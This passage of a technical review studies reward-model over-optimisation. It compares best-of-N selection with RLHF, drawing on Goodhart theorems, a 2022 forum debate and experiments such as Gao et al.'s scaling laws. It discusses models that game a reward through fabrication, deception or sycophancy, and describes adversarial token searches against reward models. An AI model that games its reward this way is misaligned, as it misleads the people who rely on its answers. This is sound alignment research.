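Both bounds summarise the reward model's errors in one number, but the outcome at large N depends on more than that number, above all on whether the errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as in a power law.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assume that the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error. They keep only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and study how the true quality of those answers changes as the threshold rises. A quantilizer selects answers in exactly this way, and best-of-N with a large N comes close.

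An answer can pass a high threshold because it is good or because its error is large. The table compares an average answer with one that is a point better, and shows how many times more often the better one passes.

| Error distribution | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 100 | True quality as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 15,000 | about 10⁴³ | Keeps rising |
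| Exponential, falling as e^{−x} | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off |
| Power law, falling as x^{−3} | 1.37 | 1.03 | Returns to the base model's average |

When reward errors follow a bell curve, large errors are so unlikely that nearly every answer scoring above a high threshold must also be good. If the errors follow a power law instead, an extra point of quality barely changes an answer's chance of passing the threshold, so the answers that pass are about as good as answers drawn at random.

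In the theorems, average true quality rises without limit as N grows if true quality has no upper bound and the error's tail is light enough that the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, goes to zero as t grows. The average returns to the base model's if the error is heavy-tailed and meets a mild regularity condition, and true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. Exponential errors have tails that are too heavy for the first result and too light for the second. With such errors, the gain levels off at one standard deviation if true quality follows a standard bell curve.

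*Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates best-of-N itself, with up to 512 draws, and finds the same three patterns. True quality kept rising with bell-curve errors and never turned down with Laplace errors, which have exponential tails. With Student t errors, which have power-law tails, it rose and then fell when the tails were heavy enough, but was still rising at 512 draws with the lightest tails tested. A heavy tail may therefore make no difference at the values of N that developers use. The limits in the theorems are also idealisations, because a language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, so its errors have a maximum.

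*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. It proves that the expected reward for this class can grow no faster than a power of log N. This rules out the extreme case from the previous section, where a tiny KL divergence produces an unlimited proxy score. The bound doesn't show that the selected answers are good, and it doesn't cover rewards with power-law tails.

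### When errors depend on quality

If the errors are independent of quality, the worst outcome in the limit is that selected answers are no better on average than the base model's. Selection can make answers worse than the base model's average only if errors and quality are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case where poor answers tend to have larger errors than good ones. True quality is never negative and averages 1 under the base model, but the average among selected answers falls to zero, the lowest possible value, as the threshold rises.

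Light-tailed errors don't help much if they depend on true quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on answers within one standard deviation of the mean, and no errors on the rest. It is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the answers with very high scores come from the middle group, because a mediocre answer with a large error is far more common than an outstanding one. As the score threshold rises, the average true quality of the answers that pass approaches one standard deviation above the mean, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better answers in the middle group need less error to pass. The average never exceeds that level.

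This matters for the safety argument because mediocre answers are what the base model produces most. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence may also explain why experimenters see over-optimisation with reward models whose scores look light-tailed, since the features that inflate a score may themselves be undesirable. *Whether or Where?* simulates some settings in which the size of the error varies from answer to answer. In the worst of them, best-of-N did worse than picking at random, and in one setting where it failed, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

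### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues ask at which N over-optimisation begins, and call that point the hacking threshold. As before, let u be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true score of answers at that rank. The average true score of best-of-N is then

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As N grows, the weight N u^{N−1} moves towards the top ranks. If the true score falls with rank near the top, f must eventually fall too. Take r(u) = u − ½u⁵⁰, so that the true score follows the proxy rank closely until about the top 6% and then drops to one half. Best-of-N reaches its peak at N = 11:

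| N | Average true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that f, the average true score at each N, has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true score. The theorem requires that a larger N always shifts probability towards answers ranked higher by reward, and that the proportional change in an answer's probability from a small increase in N rises with its rank. Best-of-N meets both conditions, but the theorem is too broad as stated. For example, if answers are good when they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top one in 10,000, and worthless otherwise, best-of-N returns a good answer 40% of the time at N = 1, 56% at N = 5, 1% at N = 100 and almost always at N = 100,000, so f has both a peak and a trough.

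The conclusion does hold if r(u) itself rises to a single peak and then falls. In that case f has at most one peak, and the hacking threshold is where its derivative is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

If the solution is below 1, a single draw is already best. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, for instance from a stronger and more expensive judge. The sample must also include enough top-ranked answers to show where r(u) starts to fall, which is hard when that happens in the top 1 in 10,000 answers.

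### Selection rules that stop the limit from growing

Several proposed repairs separate the number of draws from the amount of trust in the reward model. The table gives the chance that each rule returns each answer from the batch of four about why the sky is blue, whose proxy scores are 0.3, 1.2, 2.2 and −0.9.

| Rule | Vague | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
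| Best-of-4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 1 | 9.6% | 23.5% | 64.0% | 2.9% |
| Chi-squared pessimism, η = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Random pick from the top half | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Soft best-of-N chooses among its draws with probability proportional to e^{βr̂}, where r̂ is the reward model's score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. For a fixed β, no answer can become more than e^β times as likely as under the base model, however many draws there are. Their regret analysis uses a measure of reward error that equals the mean squared error at β = 0 and gives more weight to the largest errors as β grows, until only the worst one matters. Their results favour smoothing most when the reward model is poor.

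Chi-squared pessimism, the rule that Huang and colleagues propose, aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\max\left(0, \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\eta}\right)$$

Here η sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is the cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws N answers and uses them to estimate λ. It then accepts each of a batch of draws with a probability proportional to its weight, the factor that multiplies π_base(y). The weight is zero for scores below λ and rises linearly above it, so if scores run from 0 to 1, the weight can't go much above 1/η. The name comes from the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared density ratio and so penalises large ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

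With the best η, the regret is at most about √(Cε²), which matches the lower bound for any method. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.03, compared with 0.31 for best-of-N at its best N, again ignoring constants. More draws can't push the regret above this upper bound, although regret that starts lower can still rise towards it. But the best η depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

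Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, it picks from the top 100. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/16, and M stays the same however large N becomes. In the bound on the shortfall, Mε replaces the term that grew with N, and the only other loss is a 1/N term, which shrinks as N grows. The worthless answer that turned up once in 20,000 draws now appears in at most about 0.08% of outputs once N is large, while best-of-100,000 returned it 99% of the time. Sriraman and Block also show that chi-squared pessimism can do far worse than their rule on win rate. They still expect developers who don't mind tuning N to prefer plain best-of-N, because M needs tuning too.

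All of these rules would return the false answer about the sky at least half the time. They limit how much selection amplifies an error but don't detect it. *From Curiosity to Caution* tries to change the ranking by subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score. That could help with unfamiliar answers, but the false answer is fluent and ordinary, so the estimated uncertainty may be low.

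### Errors on another model's answers

The bounds of Huang and colleagues and of Sriraman and Block depend on the reward model's error on the base model's answers. A developer may download a reward model that someone else trained, or keep an old one after updating the base model. The bounds still hold in both cases, but only with the error on the current base model's answers, which the developer may never have measured.

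A reward model's error on the old model's answers puts only a weak limit on its error on the new model's answers. If the new model makes some answers K times as likely as the old model did, the mean squared error can be up to K times as large, and selection can multiply it by N again. K can be huge even for similar models. If the new model makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. A reward model with ε = 0.01 on the old model's answers then has no useful guarantee on the new model's, even at N = 1.

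Averaging over prompts causes a similar problem, because the theorems apply to one prompt at a time. A mean squared error of 0.0001 across all prompts could come entirely from one prompt in a thousand, with a mean squared error of 0.1 on that prompt. At N = 10, the bound on that prompt's error after selection would be as large as the whole scale. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation begins on a particular prompt. A developer who uses one N for every prompt will set it too high for some of them.

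## Worked comparisons of selecting outputs and retraining the model

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N can use the same faulty reward model, so the practical question is which makes the faults worse. Alignment researchers argued about this on a forum in December 2022. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) didn't seem worse to him than other ways of making a language model useful, such as generating 100 outputs and having a second model select the best. He added that many readers disagreed, but that he had not heard an argument he found compelling.

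A commenter who posts as davidad offered one in four steps:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. People prefer an impressive fabrication that looks well reasoned to "I don't know".
2. In human writing, the features that raters go by, such as looking well reasoned, are correlated with the features they care about, such as being consistent with other information. A model trained to predict text keeps some of these correlations.
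3. Reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break the correlations, because it rewards only what the raters notice.
4. Selecting among finished outputs preserves the correlations, so an answer that passes is more likely to have the underlying quality.

Participants called the failure in step 3 "causal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, so the tallest of a thousand strangers should be an above-average player. Giving one of the strangers thicker soles would make them taller without improving how they play.

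### Two correlated qualities

Erik Jenner gave the simplest version of the argument for selection. Suppose the persuasiveness and truth of the base model's answers each follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average, and raters reward only persuasiveness. Jenner did not specify the correlation between persuasiveness and truth, so this example uses 0.5.

The most persuasive of 1,000 answers averages 3.24 in persuasiveness. With a correlation of 0.5, each extra point of persuasiveness comes with half a point of truth on average, so the same answer averages 1.62 in truth. If retraining instead raises the average persuasiveness of a single answer to 3.24 and changes nothing else, average truth stays at zero.

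Jenner expects something like the second outcome because changing a model's weights alters the mechanisms that produce its answers. If partly separate mechanisms produce truth and high ratings, training can strengthen one without the other, while selection leaves both unchanged. He said he was unsure what kinds of changes RLHF makes, and the example assumes the harmful kind.

### Three competing skills

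Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a model in which training finds the harmful change by itself. The language model has three parts. Part A tries to be both true and persuasive, part B only true, and part C only persuasive. Each part produces a random amount of its speciality (a, b or c) from a bell curve, and the weights w, which are never negative and sum to one, determine how much each part contributes:

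$$\text{truth} = w_A a + w_B b, \qquad \text{persuasiveness} = w_A a + w_C c$$

Selection leaves the weights alone. Among answers with a given persuasiveness, average truth rises by a fixed amount for each extra point:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{w_A^2\sigma_A^2}{w_A^2\sigma_A^2 + w_C^2\sigma_C^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each part's output. (The formula in Marks's comment leaves out the squares.) Training for persuasiveness, by contrast, changes the weights and puts everything on whichever of A and C is more persuasive on average.

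For a numerical case, let the weights start at one third each, let all three standard deviations be 1, and let part B average 1. Best-of-36 then happens to match the trained model's persuasiveness:

| Averages of A and C | Method | Persuasiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, C = 2 | Base model | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| | Best-of-36 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| | Training | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| A = 2, C = 1 | Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
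| | Best-of-36 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| | Training | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Training removes all the truth in the first case, but in the second, where honest persuasion is easier than deception, it produces more truth than selection does. The model therefore supports step 3 of davidad's argument only if deception is the easier way to persuade. Marks also used it to show how selection can become uncompetitive. If C averaged 5 and A averaged 1, matching the trained model's persuasiveness would take several billion draws.

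Paul Christiano objected that the result comes from a limit on what the model can do. Because the weights must sum to one, a single set of weights can't raise truth and persuasiveness together once B's weight is used up, while selection avoids this limit by generating many answers. Marks acknowledged that this assumption worried him most, since he had no idea how far a real model's abilities trade off against one another. He also doubted that the example explained the over-optimisation seen in practice, because best-of-N over-optimises in practice too but never does in his example.

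### The target of KL-regularised training

Both examples leave out the penalty on KL divergence that developers usually add. Shlegeris replied to davidad that with this penalty, reinforcement learning also reweights the base model's answers and doesn't generally seem to cause more causal Goodhart than best-of-N.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the e^{βr} formula given earlier, on which his reply rests. With π₀ for the base model, training maximises the expected proxy score r minus the weighted penalty:

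$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Define the reweighted distribution π*(y) = π₀(y)e^{βr(y)}/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π₀ = Zπ*e^{−βr} into the KL term makes the expected scores cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and e^{βr} as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring answer.

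The penalty changes the outcome of Jenner's example. Multiplying a pair of correlated bell curves by e^{βr} shifts their averages without changing their spread. If the new average persuasiveness is 3.24, the new average truth is 1.62, the same as with best-of-1,000. The KL divergence from the base model is 5.25 nats for this shift, but 7.0 nats for raising persuasiveness alone by the same amount, because the base model rarely writes answers that are that persuasive but only average in truth. The penalty is therefore smaller for the change that keeps the correlation. In the first case of the three-skill model, reweighting to an average persuasiveness of 2.00 would give a truth of 1.17, the same as selection, but no setting of the model's weights produces that distribution.

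davidad had thought that the penalty in RLHF only limited each training step, and said that learning otherwise made him feel slightly better about the method, though not much. A tiny penalty wouldn't preserve the correlations and a huge one would stop the model from learning, so he saw a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. LawrenceC, another commenter, answered that selection has the same trade-off when it demands a high enough score.

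Shlegeris later clarified that he didn't think the two methods gave the same results. He claimed that one would need to know the joint distribution of the raters' scores and true quality to say which method does worse at a given score. Both sides also cited measurements by Leo Gao and colleagues, who found a similar relation between proxy and true score for the two methods but a larger KL divergence for reinforcement learning.

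The methods also differ in how far they shift the output distribution on each prompt. With β = 1, retraining raises the average score by one point and shifts the distribution by 0.5 nats on a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 3, the score rises by nine points and the shift is 4.5 nats. Best-of-N shifts the distribution by the same number of nats on both prompts. Retraining will therefore shift the model further on prompts where the reward model is unusually erratic.

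### When selection breaks the correlation

Very strong selection can destroy a correlation without changing the model. Jenner raised this objection to step 4, and suggested that selection may seem safer only because nobody selects strongly enough to match a fine-tuned model's ratings.

Suppose that truth and persuasiveness are correlated as before, but that no possible answer lies outside a circle with a radius of 4 around the average answer. An answer at the extreme of persuasiveness then has no room left for truth:

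| Persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | 1.34 |
| 3.5 | 1.17 |
| 3.9 | 0.48 |
| 4.0 | 0.00 |

With ten million draws, the winner almost always has persuasiveness above 3.9, so its average truth is below 0.5. Exponential reweighting approaches the same edge as β grows. In the earlier hacking-threshold example, reweighting by e^{βu}, where u is the answer's rank, peaks at an average true score of 0.82, just below best-of-N's peak. The score then declines to the same level as it does under best-of-N.

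davidad expected the boundary of real answers to look more like a square than a circle, with some maximally approved answers also being maximally useful. In a square that extends 4 standard deviations each way, the most persuasive answers still average about 2 in truth. Jenner wasn't sure. If raters prefer simple answers because they can judge them confidently, and simple answers to hard questions tend to be false, the most approved answers could be bad ones. Rohin Shah thought that if one separates the two problems, selection might even suffer more from extremes, since it can reach a high score only through increasingly extreme outputs, whereas training can change how the model produces its answers.

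The amount of selection matters more here than the method. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences 30 or more nats from the base model, while nobody will ever run best-of-e³⁰, which would take about 10¹³ draws. But he didn't think best-of-e³⁰ was clearly safe either. It would return the e⁻³⁰ hack from the earlier table up to 63% of the time. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*, a post from the same month, recommends aiming for a high score that people still regularly achieve, but says this also exploits raters, and does so more as the score becomes more extreme.

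### One faulty sentence among a million

LawrenceC also gave the clearest example of a difference between the two kinds of reweighting. A base model writes a million ordinary sentences and one other sentence, all equally often. The ordinary sentences have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, but the reward model mistakenly gives the other sentence 100,000.

Best-of-100 raises the average score of the ordinary sentences it returns to about 99. It returns the faulty sentence whenever that sentence is in the batch, which is about once in 10,000 batches. Exponential reweighting needs β = 1 to reach the same ordinary average. The million ordinary sentences then have a total weight of about 10⁴ × e¹⁰⁰, against e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the faulty one, so the reweighted model essentially always writes the faulty sentence.

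A heavier penalty doesn't rescue the method:

| β | Average score of ordinary sentences | Share of the faulty sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 1 in a million |
| 0.000046 | 50.04 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000138 | 50.12 | about 50% |
| 0.0002 | 50.17 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 99.00 | almost 100% |

The faulty sentence already makes up most of the output by the time the ordinary sentences have improved by a fifth of a point. Best-of-N avoids this because it uses only the ranking of the scores, so it would treat a score of 101 the same as 100,000. It can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, whereas the exponential rule has such a limit only if the scores have an upper limit.

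LawrenceC had allowed for this with a parenthetical exception for large errors that clipping removes. If the developer replaces every score above 100 with 100, the faulty sentence gets the same weight as the best ordinary ones. At β = 1, it then makes up about one in 10,000 outputs, the same as with best-of-100. The threshold has to be accurate, though, because if the developer clipped at 110 instead, the faulty sentence would still make up 69% of outputs.

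Replacing the KL penalty with the chi-squared penalty described earlier is also of limited help. With the cutoff at 97, the ordinary average is again 99, but the faulty sentence still has a 69% share because its score is so large.

Clipping has drawbacks when extreme scores are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded by profit. If the developer clipped its rewards, the agent would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Clipping also doesn't correct errors within the normal range, such as the 2.2 points for the false answer about the sky.

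Only experiments can show how often such sentences exist for real reward models. Kwa and colleagues used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scores highly. The highest-scoring one was only 1.9 points above the average for Llama 2-chat's answers, and Llama 2-chat's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Exponential reweighting would need a β of about 700 to offset that low a probability. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a worse one, but it found no score close to 100,000.

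Capping the density ratio also makes a rare error harder to discover. A developer reviewing the base model's outputs would have to read about a million to expect to see the faulty sentence once, while the reweighted model would produce it immediately. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this difference in their repair method. They collect expert labels on outputs that optimisation might lead to, correct the judge that supplies the scores, and only then train the model. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking persisted when the judge was corrected on the base model's outputs, but their method reduced it.

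*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the two rules on real reward models and finds that the best true score grows in the same way under both as the amount of comparison data increases. For the exponential rule, it reweights a fixed pool of 8,192 base-model answers per prompt. Such a pool would contain a one-in-a-million answer less than 1% of the time, so the experiment tests how the rules handle common errors and has little bearing on the faulty sentence.

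### Whether real training reaches the target

Toy models can disprove general claims, such as the claim that selection always preserves correlations or that a KL penalty makes the two methods equivalent. But they can't show how common the bad cases are, because their conclusions depend on an assumed relation between proxy and true score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a later forum post, treats the reward model's error as independent noise. A commenter on the post finds that assumption implausible for the cases people worry about most. A superhumanly manipulative research proposal wouldn't mislead a judge the way random noise does.

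The toy models also assume that training produces π*, the best possible model. Korbak and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to represent π*, and training may also stop short of it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Christiano thought that without a penalty, the comparison with selection would depend on the details of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and he didn't know which method would do better.

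Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a checker that only accepts or rejects. If a base model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, a quarter of its accepted answers are wrong. In theory, neither exponential reweighting nor best-of-N changes that share. Exponential reweighting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, whatever the value of β, and best-of-N has to choose at random among accepted answers.

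To see what training does, Li and colleagues used a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Every answer was a two-digit string, so they could calculate the probability of each of the 100 possible answers at every step. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed.

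Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the average rose to 16%, although one of the ten runs accounted for much of the rise and the median was 11%. With triple the learning rate, the wrong share in that condition rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

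This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. Training on a problem where the checker accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer on every problem, and training on one where the checker rejects it makes the model less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

davidad was therefore right that training can do something to a hack that reweighting cannot, but the effect goes in both directions. Training suppressed the hacks that worked in few places, which best-of-N would have passed on in full. The hacks it amplified worked almost everywhere, as a reward model's general taste for long or confident answers would.

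## Experiments with an imperfect score and a known true one

The harm from selection depends on how the proxy score relates to the true score on real answers. Measuring that relationship requires a true score for every answer that selection might return, and people can't judge thousands of answers to each of hundreds of prompts. Researchers therefore replace the human judge with a large reward model, or use questions with known answers, such as school arithmetic. Carey's 2019 quantilizer experiments were an early version of this approach, with a true score written into the simulation.

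### A reward model in place of the human judge

The best-known experiment of this kind is in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The true score was the output of a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score. They shifted the proxy and gold scores so that the base model averaged zero on both.

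This setup meets step 2 of the safety argument about as well as a developer could hope. The proxy models were trained on the base model's own answers, and the labels had no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as the better one.

Best-of-N over-optimised anyway. As N grew, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The paper shows what a small proxy (12 million parameters) selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

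| N | Answer returned, in summary | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something with holes is for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

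The right answer appeared within the first ten draws, but by the thirtieth a wrong answer with a higher proxy score had replaced it. All the wrong answers that outscored it are readable English. Results on single questions change abruptly like this, and the true score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

To get a value for every N without drawing fresh batches, Gao and colleagues reused a method from *WebGPT*. Sort a pool of M answers from the lowest proxy score to the highest. In a random batch of N answers from that pool, the answer in place i wins with probability

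$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

because the other N − 1 answers must all come from the i − 1 places below it. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the average result of best-of-N.

Gao and colleagues then fitted curves to the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

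The α terms describe the initial gain, and the β terms describe how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Their values differ between methods and between proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

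The best-of-N curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the curve peaked at N = 148, or 4 nats, the answers at N = 60,000 would still keep 66% of the peak gain. The gain would disappear at 16 nats, after about 24 million draws. On this formula, a developer who overshoots the best N moderately loses part of the benefit. The reinforcement learning curve returns to the base model's level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

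Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, while four times as much new data helped considerably.

A stronger base model didn't reduce the exploitation. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of base model, 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The larger model's answers started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

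### The same proxies under reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained models against these proxies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain in gold score, and the gold score started to fall at a larger divergence. The divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

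This supports the safety argument. Best-of-N achieved a given improvement while staying much closer to the base model, and according to step 3 of the argument, reward models become unreliable far from that model.

The comparison looks different when the proxy score measures the amount of optimisation. At equal proxy scores, best-of-N and reinforcement learning had similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning's gold score was somewhat lower at first but later reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues' human judges had also seen little difference between the methods at equal proxy scores.

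At the same proxy score, the reinforcement-learned models did not have much lower gold scores than best-of-N, as would be expected if distance from the base model caused the reward errors, since they were much farther away. Much of their extra distance probably came from changes that barely affected either score. For example, if a base model starts one answer in 1,000 with "Certainly", training it to start every answer that way adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence and may leave the quality of the answers unchanged. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

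Best-of-N therefore protects a developer largely because the proxy score stays modest. A developer who draws enough samples to reach a higher proxy score should expect about the same loss of quality as from reinforcement learning.

In these experiments, models trained with the KL penalty reached higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence but the same gold scores, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. This result is relevant to Shlegeris's defence of reinforcement learning, which relied on the penalty, but Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

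Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. In their calculation, training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is β′d log k higher than with a single round, and the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. They didn't test this, and they expected the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

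### Extreme scores outside the base model's range

Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that Starling 7B-alpha scores highly and found nothing like the faulty sentence with a score of 100,000. They used accelerated coordinate gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string to raise its score and that comes from research on attacks against language models. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens.

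The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat, so best-of-N would need about 10⁵⁸² draws to find it. Its log-probability averages about −10 nats per token over 133 tokens, close to the −10.4 nats of tokens picked uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary, so the string is almost random noise under the base model. Similar strings may exploit the same fault, and together they are more probable than any one of them, but there would have to be an astronomical number of them for best-of-N to be likely to draw one in a practical number of samples.

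The string's reward was also unremarkable, at 2.24 compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama 2-chat's own answers, a difference of about 2.6 points. (The paper's later arithmetic fits an average of −0.33, not +0.33, which would make the difference 1.9.) Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model giving this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but raise its average reward by only 0.026 points. Best-of-N reaches the same divergence at about 1.7 million draws. If scores follow a bell curve, the answer it selects would be about five standard deviations above the average.

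In a separate test, Starling scored 16,000 texts that Llama 2-chat wrote. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, with no sign of a heavy tail. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. Those from an older reward model with 1.4 billion parameters were roughly bell-shaped, but Starling's included more extreme values than a bell curve would.

These measurements support best-of-N where the danger is gibberish that only a search or long training would find. They are weaker evidence about scoring errors on readable text, which may be too rare to show up in 16,000 answers, or may depend on quality without giving the scores a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is the most likely reason that Gao and colleagues' proxies were over-optimised. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than open ones, or that a better search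 might find heavy tails in open models too.

### Arithmetic with known answers

School mathematics has a true score that doesn't depend on another reward model. Huang and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of short grade-school word problems, and generated about 20,000 answers to each problem with each of several base models. They simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing answers from these pools and scoring them with four open reward models.

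With OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters from the OpenAssistant project, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model after best-of-8,192:

| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
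| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

Within each row, the base model, the pool of answers, N and the limit on the density ratio are all the same. Only the scorer changes, and for Mistral-7B this turns a loss of 12% into a gain of 64%. All sixteen cases stayed within what the base model already produces, but OASST still made the results worse than no selection. OASST's losses also came after far fewer draws than in the parabola above, where the answers stayed better than the base model's until 24 million draws.

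Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one problem, using answers from Gemma-2-2B. The reward model ARMO-RM scored at least one right answer above every wrong one, so drawing more answers to that problem eventually leads best-of-N to select a right one.

Huang and colleagues also tested chi-squared pessimism, their rule for limiting trust in the reward model. With OASST, it turned all four losses into small gains, between 0.3% and 5.2%. With ARMO-RM, a good reward model, Mistral-7B gained less under pessimism (53%) than under best-of-N (64%). The comparison also favors pessimism, because they picked the best penalty strength but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed similarly.

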